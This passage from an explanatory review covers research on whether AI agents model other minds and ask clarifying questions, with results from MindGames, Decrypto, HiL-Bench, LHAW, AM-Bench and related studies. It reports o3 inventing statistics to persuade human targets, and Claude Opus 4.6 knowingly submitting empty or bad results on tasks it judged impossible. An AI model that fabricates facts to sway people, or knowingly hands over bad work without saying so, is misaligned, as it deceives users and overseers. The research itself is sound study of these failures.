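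| Target | Condition | People won | o3 won | Games counted (people, o3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Revealed | 22% | 65% | about 200 each |
| Program | Hidden | 29% | 6% | about 200 each |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 35% | 66% | 62, 35 |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 34% | 51% | 44, 43 |
| Person with own values | Revealed | 54% | 94% | 48, 18 |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 37% | 43% | 57, 23 |

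o3 beat human persuaders in the revealed condition of both experiments. In the hidden conditions its lead wasn't statistically significant, so we can only say that it did about as well as people or better.

o3 managed this while hardly asking anything. In the hidden condition of the role-play experiment, it made 0.4 appeals per game and people made 1.6. o3 made more appeals (2.2) in the revealed condition, even though it already had the answers there. People made far more appeals against the program (6.1 per game) than they did in the role-play experiment. Moore and colleagues take this difference to mean that people reason explicitly about minds only when they have to, because it takes effort.

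To see what had changed the targets' minds, the researchers worked out what the program would have chosen after the same conversations. In the hidden role-play games, o3 and human persuaders would each have persuaded the program 2% of the time, though o3 persuaded 51% of the actual targets and humans persuaded 34%. So neither was winning by giving the target the right two facts.

Across the role-play games, though, the targets never chose a worse proposal than the program would have. They chose the same one 61% of the time, a different but equally good one 20% of the time, and a better one 19% of the time. Ties explain part of the difference. When proposals tie, the program keeps its original favourite, while a person may be willing to go along with the persuader if they lose nothing by it. Some rounds also had an outcome that was better for both sides.

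o3 also invented details. The game's facts say only whether a proposal raises or lowers something. But o3 told a target that extra lunch options led to 15 to 20% food waste, and told another that an ocean energy plan would spend 2% of its revenue on restoring kelp and coral. Both targets ended up choosing its proposal.

Moore and colleagues' statistical checks give little support to their suggestion that o3 persuaded human targets by flooding them with information. In the role-play experiment, the number of different facts a persuader disclosed had no clear relation to success, and longer messages were associated with less success. o3's messages were about three times as long as people's, and its advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for message length and the number of facts disclosed.

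The researchers excluded much of the data from these experiments. They collected 413 role-play games and dropped 47 that the players hadn't finished. They then dropped another 182, half of the finished games, because the target's first choice, before any messages, didn't fit the assigned values. Many targets had apparently misunderstood their role. That left 184 games instead of the planned 200, with 35 to 62 for each combination of persuader and condition. In Experiment 3, the researchers dropped 224 of the 370 finished games for a similar reason, and o3's 94% is 17 wins out of 18.

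The exclusions don't seem to explain o3's lead over people in the revealed conditions, because the lead remains when the researchers include the dropped games. In Experiment 3, o3 also did better in the revealed condition than in the hidden one, and this difference was larger for o3 than for people, but neither result remains statistically significant with the dropped games included.

### Does o3 lack a model of other minds?

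The 2025 paper concluded that planning theory of mind is "cleanly present in humans and absent in LLMs". On this view, people have a causal model in which beliefs and values produce choices, so they can see that the effect of a disclosure depends on the target's values, and they notice when they don't know those values. o3, on this account, has learned only associations. It can use them to match a target's likes with a proposal's effects when both are on the screen, but not to work out what it needs to find out. The 2026 paper still prefers this explanation but acknowledges that behaviour alone can't establish it, and lists several alternatives.

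o3 may just be bad at planning over several steps when it lacks information, whether or not a mind is involved. The rare-metals version of the game gives some support to this. If the difficulty were specific to minds, taking the minds out should have helped, but the 2025 study reports no gain in wins from doing so. Planning to change beliefs wasn't beyond every 2025 model either, since GPT-5 did it well in the tasks that Slater and colleagues set, where it had nothing to ask. They suggest that failures in real settings may come from other demands, such as metacognition, which in MindGames would include noticing what one doesn't know. But GPT-5 is a later model than o3, so we can't be sure that o3 would have done as well on those tasks.

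Limited memory is a less convincing explanation for o3. Keeping track of up to 17 pieces of information probably held people back, but o3 handled the same proposals and values well when they were all shown. It might still have trouble keeping to a plan during a hidden game. The researchers gave it only the messages of the current conversation at each turn, so it may have had to work out its strategy again each time.

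The program also differs from people in ordinary conversation because it doesn't volunteer its preferences. Models learn mostly from conversations in which people do, so o3 may struggle only when its partner is unforthcoming. It did much better with human targets, who often offered information unasked. But if that information had helped o3 choose better facts, the same messages would also have worked on the program, and they almost never did. People faced the same unforthcoming program in the hidden condition and won far more often than o3.

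GPT-4o may also have misread o3's messages. A human rater checked 74 messages from the three experiments and found that GPT-4o had missed 8 of the 34 that disclosed something and 3 of the 17 that contained an appeal. When GPT-4o misses a disclosure in a game against the program, the program never receives the fact. The error rate is high, but GPT-4o also read the messages in the revealed condition, where o3 won 65% of the time. To explain the gap between the two conditions, the errors would have to be concentrated in the hidden games.

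o1-preview's 80% with the form is the strongest evidence against the idea that models lack a causal model of minds. A list of possible questions shouldn't be enough for a model to do that well if it has no idea how values lead to choices. o1-preview looks more like a model that could play the game but didn't start by asking. Moore and colleagues would reply that knowing what to ask is an essential part of theory of mind, and that the form supplies this knowledge. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "theory of mind" should cover. Which explanation is right makes little difference to an agent's user, since the agent fails to ask either way, but it matters more to a developer because a failure to start asking should be easier to fix than a missing model of minds.

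Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with a 2026 model, so the results may not hold for current systems. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a live arena for testing models' social and strategic reasoning, is a different benchmark with the same name.

### Decrypto: a game without questions

In *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025) also tested models in live play, with a word game whose players can't ask each other anything. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords in a fixed order, such as "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane". To send Bob the code 2-3-4, Alice might give the hints "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". An eavesdropper called Eve hears the hints but doesn't know the keywords, so Alice needs hints that Bob will understand but Eve won't. Everyone sees the correct code after each turn, so Eve gradually learns what kind of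 word goes with each number.

The researchers recorded ten games between human teams and a model playing Eve, then replayed them with different models in Bob's place. The human teams had won 40% of the games, while the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), won about 17%.

They also asked models playing Alice to predict Eve's guess. Eve worked out the code on about 52% of turns. All the models except Llama 3.1 70B (2024) predicted that she would get it on nearly every turn, including the first, when she can only guess among 24 possible codes. Telling the models that Eve didn't know the keywords made no difference.

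The models didn't need to ask here, because the rules of the game told them what Eve could and couldn't know. They still reasoned as if she knew the keywords, much as other models assumed that Mary knew about the mouldy chips. They also didn't act on their predictions, since Alice should give different hints if she expects Eve to work out the code.

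## Noticing that a request leaves something out

In MindGames, the persuader knew from the rules that it had to change somebody's mind. But people making ordinary requests seldom say which details they have left out, and often haven't noticed themselves. An agent therefore has to recognise that a request is underspecified before it can decide whether to ask. A request is underspecified if it omits, or leaves ambiguous, something the agent needs to know in order to do what the person wants.

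### How researchers make a gap

Researchers usually take a task that models can already do and remove part of the instructions. In one example from *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates, then create a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". The altered version has the same files and columns but omits the calculation. The agent can question a simulated user that has the original instructions.

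The original and altered versions work like the revealed and hidden conditions described earlier. Researchers also run the altered version without letting the agent ask questions, because an agent can sometimes infer what was deleted. In the payroll task, it could probably guess the calculation from the heading "Total Earnings".

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, sort gaps into missing, ambiguous and contradictory information. Their database tasks include one of each:

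- A question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races, but nothing gives the time limit for "quick" (missing).
- A question concerns "countries in the Middle East", a region that people define differently (ambiguous).
- A question asks for statistics on schools in northern California but names schools in the south (contradictory).

According to *ICAE-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents on building whole projects, an earlier benchmark, HumanEvalComm, altered programming exercises in much the same three ways. The missing and ambiguous categories overlap, since "quick" is also vague. A contradiction comes closest to the false beliefs discussed earlier. The person asking about Californian schools may be mistaken about where they are or may have typed the wrong names, and the agent can't tell which without asking.

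Gaps also differ in when an agent could first notice them. The contradiction about the schools is visible in the request. But if someone asks for schools with a good overall rating, the request looks complete until the agent opens the database and finds seven similarly labelled rating columns. Elfeki and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) the database questions without letting it look at the data. The model found 11% of the gaps, compared with 63% when it could look. The drop was smallest for contradictions. An agent that asks all its questions before starting work would therefore miss most gaps that only the data reveals.

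### Search questions that fit two answers

*InteractComp*, published in October 2025, has 210 ambiguous search questions in English and Chinese. To write one, an annotator picks an obscure thing and a better-known one that resembles it, then describes only what they have in common. One question asks for a team sport in which players take turns to hit a fast projectile while the other side tries to intercept it in the air. Baseball fits, but the intended answer is Hornussen, a Swiss game. The annotator puts the features that set Hornussen apart, such as a plastic puck and a fan-shaped field about 300 metres long, in a description that only the simulated user can see.

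In each round the agent can search the web, ask a question that the user answers with "yes", "no" or "I don't know", or give its final answer. The researchers also tested models with only some of these options, and with the full description:

| Model | Search only | Ask only | Search and ask | Full description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 9.5% | 25.2% | 13.7% | 67.9% |
| o3 (2025) | 8.8% | 12.9% | 10.0% | 71.5% |
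| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | 8.3% | 15.2% | 11.7% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 7.3% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 59.1% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 7.8% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 40.9% |

GPT-5 scored highest, at 13.7%, among 17 models that could both search and ask. The researchers attributed the low scores to overconfidence, because models settled on an answer while they still had rounds left. Searching may also have contributed, since most of these models did worse in the table when they could search as well as ask, even though searching can only add information. They probably used up rounds on searches that couldn't settle which sport the user meant, and took the results as confirmation. Claude Sonnet 4 asked a question in only 11% of its rounds.

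Every model had standing instructions to identify all missing information before answering, along with a warning that its first understanding was probably incomplete. Models that still don't ask after such a warning have presumably failed to see how it applies to the question.

When the models had to ask, GPT-5's accuracy doubled. Other models gained much less, probably because they didn't know what to ask. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 8% to 18% at best and DeepSeek-V3.1 from 10% to 24%. GPT-4o-mini (2024) got 8% when free to ask and never more than 6% when forced to ask. These figures come from a sample of 50 questions, so Claude's gain was five more correct answers.

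The models' mistakes show the same split. In 70.5% of its failures, GPT-5 answered after asking little or nothing, while in 87.8% of its failures, Claude Sonnet 4 searched and asked questions but settled on the wrong candidate. In one failed attempt at the Hornussen question, the agent sought more information by asking the user four questions, but all of them were about features of hockey, and it answered "Ice Hockey" with 75% confidence.

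Limiting the user to yes-or-no answers also lowered some models' scores. When the user could reply freely, GPT-5 reached 25.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at about 7.6%.

These questions are harder than the ones most people ask. Someone who wanted the name of Hornussen and knew about the puck would probably mention it, but the annotators deliberately left out details that would have helped. They also rewrote any question that at least two of three test models could answer without asking. The benchmark therefore shows what these models, none of which is a 2026 model, did when a query was misleading, but not how often real queries mislead agents.

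### Several gaps in one task

HiL-Bench, which Elfeki and colleagues released in April 2026, has 300 tasks, half of them changes to existing software and half SQL database queries. Trained annotators put three to five gaps into each task, 1,131 in all. Of these gaps, 42% are pieces of missing information, 36% are ambiguities and 22% are contradictions.

Every gap had to meet seven conditions. It had to be realistic, arise naturally from the task, prevent a correct solution, and have one exact answer. The agent also had to be unable to guess that answer, find it in the materials, or infer it from the answer to another gap. These conditions ruled out details such as how many times a program should retry a failed connection, because an experienced programmer would guess three. The team then kept only tasks that models passed at most 5% of the time without asking, and that at least one model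 passed about 90% of the time when it had all the answers.

The agent asks questions through a tool that uses a language model, Llama-3.3-70B (2024), to compare each question with a list of details missing from the task. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". A broad question such as "Could you explain the requirements?" counts as irrelevant, and the agent can get only one missing detail per question.

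An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, so Elfeki and colleagues score the questions as well as the solutions. Their measure, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of questions that target a gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent resolves:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%, but the harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure. An agent that asks one perfect question and misses the other four gaps gets 33%. The formula doesn't account for how much harm a mistake does, so the score is the same whether the missed gap would have spoiled a chart or deleted a customer's records.

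The results for four models, all from 2026, were as follows. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Tasks | Passed with all information | Passed when free to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | SQL | 87% | 5% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | SQL | 86% | 17% | 23.0% | 38.0% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SQL | 89% | 34% | 60.0% | 47.0% | 52.7% |
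| Claude Opus 4.6 | SQL | 91% | 38% | 62.0% | 61.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 72% | 3% | 25.5% | 69.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Software | 64% | 2% | 30.8% | 60.6% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 88% | 7% | 38.2% | 56.6% | 41.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69% | 12% | 35.8% | 27.7% | 28.2% |

The fall in pass rates looks worse than the models' record of noticing gaps because missing one gap is enough to fail a task. Claude noticed most of the gaps in the SQL tasks but still failed most of the tasks. A typical SQL task has four gaps. If an agent finds each one 62% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all four in about 15% of attempts. It does so at least once in three attempts about 38% of the time, which is also Claude's pass rate.

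Every model found less than 40% of the gaps in the software tasks. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models have learned so many standard ways of writing software that they fill a gap with a common pattern without detecting it. An undefined business term in a database is harder to overlook.

### How agents miss gaps or fail to resolve them

A language model sorted more than 3,600 failed attempts at HiL-Bench tasks by cause, and each model family failed in a characteristic way.

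On the SQL tasks, 76 to 88% of the two GPT models' reasoning failures came from acting on a wrong belief without noticing that anything was missing. When a question asked about mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. In another task, it used a column called "economic_resilience" to represent "stable economic conditions", even though the documentation stated that the column didn't exist in the database. The GPT models asked between one and two questions per task, and being able to ask hardly changed how they failed.

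Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed that a request left something out and did nothing about it. On some SQL tasks, it wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible and then submitted an empty result. Elfeki and colleagues count a failure as an "alignment" failure if the model pursued the wrong goal or made things up. They report that Claude knowingly submitted bad work in 45% of these failures when it had no way to ask questions, and in 40% (eight of 20) when it could ask. There is little evidence of how common this behaviour is.

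Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that something was wrong, but its questions were too broad. It asked 6.6 questions per SQL task, more than the number of gaps, and fewer than half of them addressed a gap. Claude had the same problem on software tasks, where only 28% of its questions addressed a gap. The tool's strictness accounts for part of this, since a colleague who got a vague question would probably ask what the agent meant.

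Each of these failures would need a different remedy. Reminding a model that it may ask does little if it is already confident that it has the answer. If a model asks vague questions, encouraging it to ask more could make it more tiresome without making it more accurate. Elfeki and colleagues also used their question scores as a training signal, with some success.

### Later scores on HiL-Bench

Newer models do much better. On 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard with a pass rate of 79.7% over both kinds of task, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra had 65.3%. In the paper, the best of the four original models passed about 24%.

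The paper's scores and the leaderboard's are not fully comparable. On the leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro has 35.3%, up from 20% in the paper, while the older GPT models' scores have hardly changed. Scale Labs doesn't explain the difference. The best score on the leaderboard is now roughly double Claude Opus 4.6's score there. Progress was uneven, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3%, lower than the earlier GPT-5.5 at 39.7%.

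Better programming explains some of the rise, but not much. By October 2026, according to Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, several models solved about 99% of the tasks in a newer version of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that supplied HiL-Bench's software tasks. But Claude Opus 4.6 passed 69% of HiL-Bench's software tasks when it was given all the information and 12% when it had to ask for some of it. If it had made no programming errors, the 12% would have been roughly 17%.

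The new models must therefore be finding more of the gaps, or guessing the missing information. By the same arithmetic, a pass rate of 80% requires an agent to resolve about four gaps in five, even if it makes no other mistakes. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity, because 200 of the 300 tasks are public and developers can train on them or on similar ones. The agents are also told that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask about anything they can't find out for themselves. A high score therefore shows that an agent can recognise a gap when told to look for one, but not that it would do so unprompted.

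### Gaps that matter and gaps that don't

An agent shouldn't ask about everything a request leaves out, because much of it makes no difference. Elfeki and colleagues relied on human reviewers to pick gaps that matter. Pu and colleagues, whose benchmark appeared in February 2026, ran agents on the altered tasks instead and sorted the gaps by what happened:

- If every attempt fails, the gap is outcome-critical.
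- If some attempts succeed and the results vary, it is divergent.
- If every attempt succeeds, it is benign, because the agent can reliably work out what is missing.

They chose the details to remove by having a language model rate each one for how much it mattered and how easily an agent could guess it. The finished benchmark has 285 altered tasks, drawn from three existing benchmarks. For Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), the pass rates on the tasks from MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, were:

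| Type of gap | Original instructions | Detail removed | Detail removed, free to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical (50 tasks) | 100% | 14% | 70% |
| Divergent (30 tasks) | 100% | 73% | 77% |
| Benign (20 tasks) | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Being able to ask helped a lot when the missing detail was essential and little otherwise. Claude's recovery to 70% looks much better than the results on HiL-Bench, but the agent had less to find here because each task had only one or two gaps, all in the instructions.

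Whether a gap is critical depends partly on the agent. Without asking anything, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) passed 45% of the software tasks in LHAW whose gaps were labelled outcome-critical. GPT-5.2 (2025) passed none of these but all of the tasks with gaps labelled divergent or benign, which suggests that the researchers used GPT-5.2's own attempts to sort the tasks. If so, the outcome-critical tasks were chosen because GPT-5.2 had failed them, and some of its apparent gain from asking, from 0% to 71%, may come only from attempting them again.

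Replacing a detail with vague words can hurt an agent's performance more than deleting it. In a trial with 233 altered office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash (2025) passed 29.6% when the researchers deleted a detail and 19.2% when they replaced it with vague words such as "the file". The agent could not ask questions in any of these runs. Pu and colleagues suggest that agents treat a vague phrase as if its meaning were clear, whereas an omission is easier to spot.

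### Gaps that don't stop the work

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, compared gaps in a task's goal, its context (such as which data to use) and its constraints (what the agent mustn't do). They tested five 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses on 48 tasks. The effect of removing each kind of information was very different:

| What was missing | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Both |
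|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An agent that doesn't know what to produce soon gets stuck, which gives it a reason to ask. But if it doesn't know that some data is off limits, it can use the data and finish the job without hitting a problem that would show that the request left something out.

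The agents' questions in these runs got no reply. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result under complete instructions. On this estimate, answers would have raised the share of fully successful runs by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, by under 7 when it was ambiguous, and by about 3 when a constraint was missing. The larger gain for missing goals than for ambiguous ones supports Pu and colleagues' suggestion that omissions are easier to spot than vagueness.

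People have wishes that they never think to state, and an agent with access to their files will sometimes act against those wishes. This is a reason to mark an agent down for breaking a constraint that nobody had mentioned, though doing so may seem unfair, and some of these failures are due more to the user's instructions than to the agent.

How often agents asked questions also depended heavily on the harness. When instructions were unclear, agents asked a question in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw, while the same models asked in 8.5 to 10.7% of runs in the other three. A model that seems not to notice gaps in one harness may therefore ask about them in another.

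### Is a missing parameter like a hidden preference?

Most of the gaps in these benchmarks are missing parameters, such as a time limit, a file name or the format of a message. To notice a missing parameter or a hidden preference, an agent has to recognise that someone else knows something it doesn't. An agent that doesn't notice a missing time limit is unlikely to notice that it doesn't know somebody's tastes, but success with parameters is weaker evidence that it would notice a missing preference.

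One reason is that a parameter has an exact value. In one of Pu and colleagues' office tasks, the agent has to colour a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue, using the code #87CEEB. If the request left out the code, the agent would have to ask for it. But a person who wants a blue header would probably be happy with several shades. HiL-Bench excludes preferences like that, because each gap must have a single answer. It also excludes gaps where a wrong choice would leave work that is acceptable after a little polishing, and many everyday preferences are of this kind. The analyst's unstated choice between fiscal and calendar quarters might be excluded too, because an agent that guessed would be right about half the time.

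An agent can also finish a task without knowing the user's preferences. It can write a report in the wrong tone, or book a hotel in a part of town the traveller dislikes, without any sign of a problem. Missing preferences are similar in this way to the missing constraints in AM-Bench, which agents rarely asked about. Results from tasks that can't be completed without the missing information may therefore overstate how well agents notice missing preferences.

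Pu and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. They distinguish a request that can't succeed without more information from one with several valid readings, each of which leads to a complete answer. Their benchmark leaves out the second kind, which they associate with finding out people's preferences. They also discard an altered task if the deletion turns it into a different but sensible request. For example, if "find me all users between the age of 18 and 34" becomes "find me all users", an agent that returns everybody has followed its instructions perfectly. Real users send requests like that too. The agent could notice the problem only by thinking about the person, for instance by remembering that they are planning an advertising campaign aimed at young adults. Unlike noticing a missing time limit, that requires theory of mind.

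*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses requirements that are closer to what real people want. Its 100 software projects are based on freelance jobs on Upwork that clients had paid at least $4,000 for, and the missing requirements come from the clients' conversations with their freelancers. Some requirements are technical and others are decisions about how to run a business. In the paper's invented example, the agent has to find out which cancelled bookings qualify for a refund. The client could reasonably have chosen another policy, so the agent can't deduce the right one from good programming practice.

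The agents were told to clarify critical details before starting, and could ask as many questions as they liked. GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) delivered working software for 6% of the projects when it had no client to ask, 49% when it had one, and 75% when it had the complete requirements. For GLM-5.3 Flash (2026) the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. Having a client to ask therefore closed between half and two-thirds of the gap between working without one and having the complete requirements. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models tested, completing 67% of the projects.

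Even here, a client's wishes count only if a program can check them. Li and colleagues left out jobs that were mainly design, which depends heavily on the client's taste, because they couldn't grade the results objectively.

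## Deciding whether and when to ask

An agent that notices a gap in a request still has to decide whether to ask about it. An analyst who wants a quarterly table would probably welcome a question about whether to use fiscal or calendar quarters, but not one about the font.

### What an answer is worth

Since the 1960s, decision theorists have priced information by comparing the expected result of deciding now with the expected result of deciding after an answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this method to language agents. The best result an agent can expect without asking is

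V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

Here θ is something the user might want, b(θ) is the probability the agent gives it, and U(θ, a) is how well action a would serve a user who wants θ. The value of a question q is the improvement the agent can expect from asking it:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q) × V(b_y) − V(b)

Here y is a possible answer, p(y | q) is its probability, and b_y stands for the agent's probabilities after hearing it. The agent asks the most valuable question if its value outweighs the burden on the user. It then repeats the calculation, and acts once no question is worth the burden.

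Suppose a report on the right quarter is worth 10 to the analyst and a report on the wrong one is worth −5. An agent that is 70% sure the analyst means fiscal quarters can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 from acting at once. A clear answer would guarantee 10, so it is worth 4.5. The value falls as the agent becomes surer, and rises with the harm a mistake would do:

| Confidence | Result if wrong | Expected result of acting now | Value of a clear answer |
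|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 95% | −5 | 9.25 | 0.75 |
| 95% | −100 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

If the burden of a question on the analyst counts as 1, the agent should ask at 70% confidence and go ahead at 95%, unless a mistake would be very harmful, as in the last row. A fixed rule such as "ask when less than 90% sure" would wrongly have the agent go ahead in that last case.

The calculation is reliable only if the agent's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose an agent is 95% sure in cases where it is right only 70% of the time. It values the answer at 0.75, less than the 1 it would give up by asking, so it doesn't ask. The answer was actually worth 4.5, so the agent loses 3.5 on average each time it makes this choice.

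Asking is worth nothing if the answer couldn't change what the agent does. For example, if the company's financial year ends in December, its fiscal and calendar quarters are the same, so the agent should check the filings before asking the analyst. Asking is also worth less if the answer is unclear. If the analyst replies "same as last time" and the agent then has a 90% chance of picking the right quarter, its expected result is 8.5, and the question was worth 3 instead of 4.5.

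Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (both 2025) estimate these quantities. Each model assigned a probability to each possible intention, predicted the answers to each candidate question, and then re-estimated the probabilities of the intentions given each answer. The tasks included guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, choosing a flight and shopping from a vague request. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold.

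The best threshold depended on the penalty for each question. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played the guessing and diagnosis games, the best alternative to the value-of-information method was a 90% threshold at a penalty of 0.01 and a 50% threshold at 0.10. At 0.20, never asking was best and scored 0, while the value-of-information method scored −0.96. An agent that asks only when a question is worth the penalty shouldn't do worse on average than one that never asks, so the model probably overestimated the value of the answers.

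### How agents estimate their own uncertainty

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, June 2026) compares four ways to estimate an agent's confidence. A developer can use the probabilities the model assigns to the words it writes, run the model several times and measure how much its responses disagree, or train a separate program to predict its errors. The fourth and simplest way is to ask the model how sure it is. Matsnev argues that this is the only practical choice for agents built on commercial models. Providers seldom expose the internals of these models, and repeating every step many times is slow and expensive.

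A single confidence score doesn't show why the agent is unsure. An agent told to "find me a shirt" might hesitate because the shop sells many similar shirts or because the user hasn't mentioned a size. Only the missing size is a reason to ask the user. Matsnev therefore has the agent separately report its confidence in its next action and its uncertainty about the request at each step. Request uncertainty is 0 if the request is complete, 0.5 if it leaves at least one detail open, and 1 if it lacks critical details. The agent must ask if request uncertainty is 0.5 or higher.

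Matsnev tested this on GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GLM-4.7 (all 2025) and Qwen3.5-35B (2026). Half of the shopping and household tasks were incomplete, such as "put a mug somewhere". The score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which HiL-Bench also uses. Precision here is the share of the agent's decisions to ask that were about incomplete requests, and recall is the share of incomplete requests that it asked about. With two numbers, the models averaged 0.68 on the household tasks and 0.46 on the shopping tasks. That was about 0.28 higher than with a single confidence score, and 0.21 higher than with a single score that the agent could look back on at later steps.

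These scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent that asked every time would get an F1 of 0.67 (50% precision and 100% recall). Accuracy is more informative because it also credits an agent for not asking when the request is complete. The models decided correctly about 68% of the time on household tasks and 49% on shopping tasks, compared with 50% for a coin toss. GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on only a tenth of the incomplete shopping requests.

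The cut-off of 0.5 was no more dependable than the confidence thresholds that Dong and colleagues tested. When Matsnev raised it to 0.75 on the household tasks, DeepSeek's F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.88, but GPT-5.1's fell from 0.64 to 0.07. Reporting a second score may also distract the agent. Average task success was 28.6% with one score and 27.0% with two, a difference that could be due to chance. In some failed runs, the agent spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task.

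GPT-5.1 was also far too confident in its actions. On every set of tasks, its confidence exceeded its actual success rate by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points. The invented agent that was 95% sure and right 70% of the time has a gap of 25 points, near the bottom of this range. The comparison is rough, because an agent can understand a request perfectly and still fail the task. Matsnev concludes that better estimates will require changing the model itself, not just its prompt.

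### When in a task to ask

A question can also come too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give the example of an agent that takes 30 actions to build the wrong table before it realises that the user meant fiscal quarters. They put an upper limit on what an answer can be worth at time t:

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing detail. If an answer was worth 4.5 at the start and 60% of the actions so far relied on the wrong calendar, the answer is now worth at most 1.8. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo its work, which fits sent emails better than tables.

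To measure the effect, the May 2026 study used 84 tasks from LHAW, Pu and colleagues' benchmark, and prevented the agents from asking questions. The researchers instead supplied the missing information at a set point in each run, in a message such as "By the way, I should have mentioned...". They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on the tool-use tasks only, DeepSeek V3.2 (all 2025), in more than 6,000 runs. The figures below are pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. "Goal" means the request didn't make clear what to produce, and "input" means it didn't say which data to use.

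| When the information arrived | Goal, tool use | Input, tool use | Goal, code repair | Goal, office work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

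On the tool-use tasks, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through a run did almost as well as agents that had it from the start, while agents that learned it at 70% did no better than agents that never learned it. These runs took 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means the first or second action. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually. Gulati and colleagues recommend confirming the goal within the first few actions and asking about inputs in the first half of the run.

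The evidence for these windows is thin. The tool-use figures for goals come from 18 task-model pairs, so 0.78 is 14 successes and 0.39 is seven. The advantage of learning about inputs at 30% or 50% is about one pair in 28. In code repair, late answers about the goal still helped a lot, which contradicts the statement in the paper's abstract that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. One reason may be that an agent can rewrite code, and another is that some of those runs were so short that all five points fell on the same action. In office work, the timing of answers about goals made no clear difference, but the agents mostly failed even with complete instructions.

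Delay also makes the agent waste more work. In the office tasks, when the answer came 10% of the way through, none of the actions taken before it were ones a fully informed agent would have skipped. When it came 90% of the way through, 22% were. Some of those actions may still have been useful exploration.

An agent can't ask everything at the start, though, because some gaps show up only when it looks at the data, as in HiL-Bench's database questions. It probably makes sense to settle the goal first, then look through the material and ask about any remaining gaps before building anything that depends on them.

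The team also gave three of the models a tool for asking and watched what they did in 300 sessions of office work:

| Model | Ask rate | Average point of first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | none |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks within the best window, but their sessions don't show that the models lost much by waiting. Early answers about the goal helped most clearly in the tool-use tasks, while these sessions were office work, where early answers helped no more than late ones. The label "over-clarifier" for GPT-5.2 is also doubtful, since every request in these sessions had something missing.

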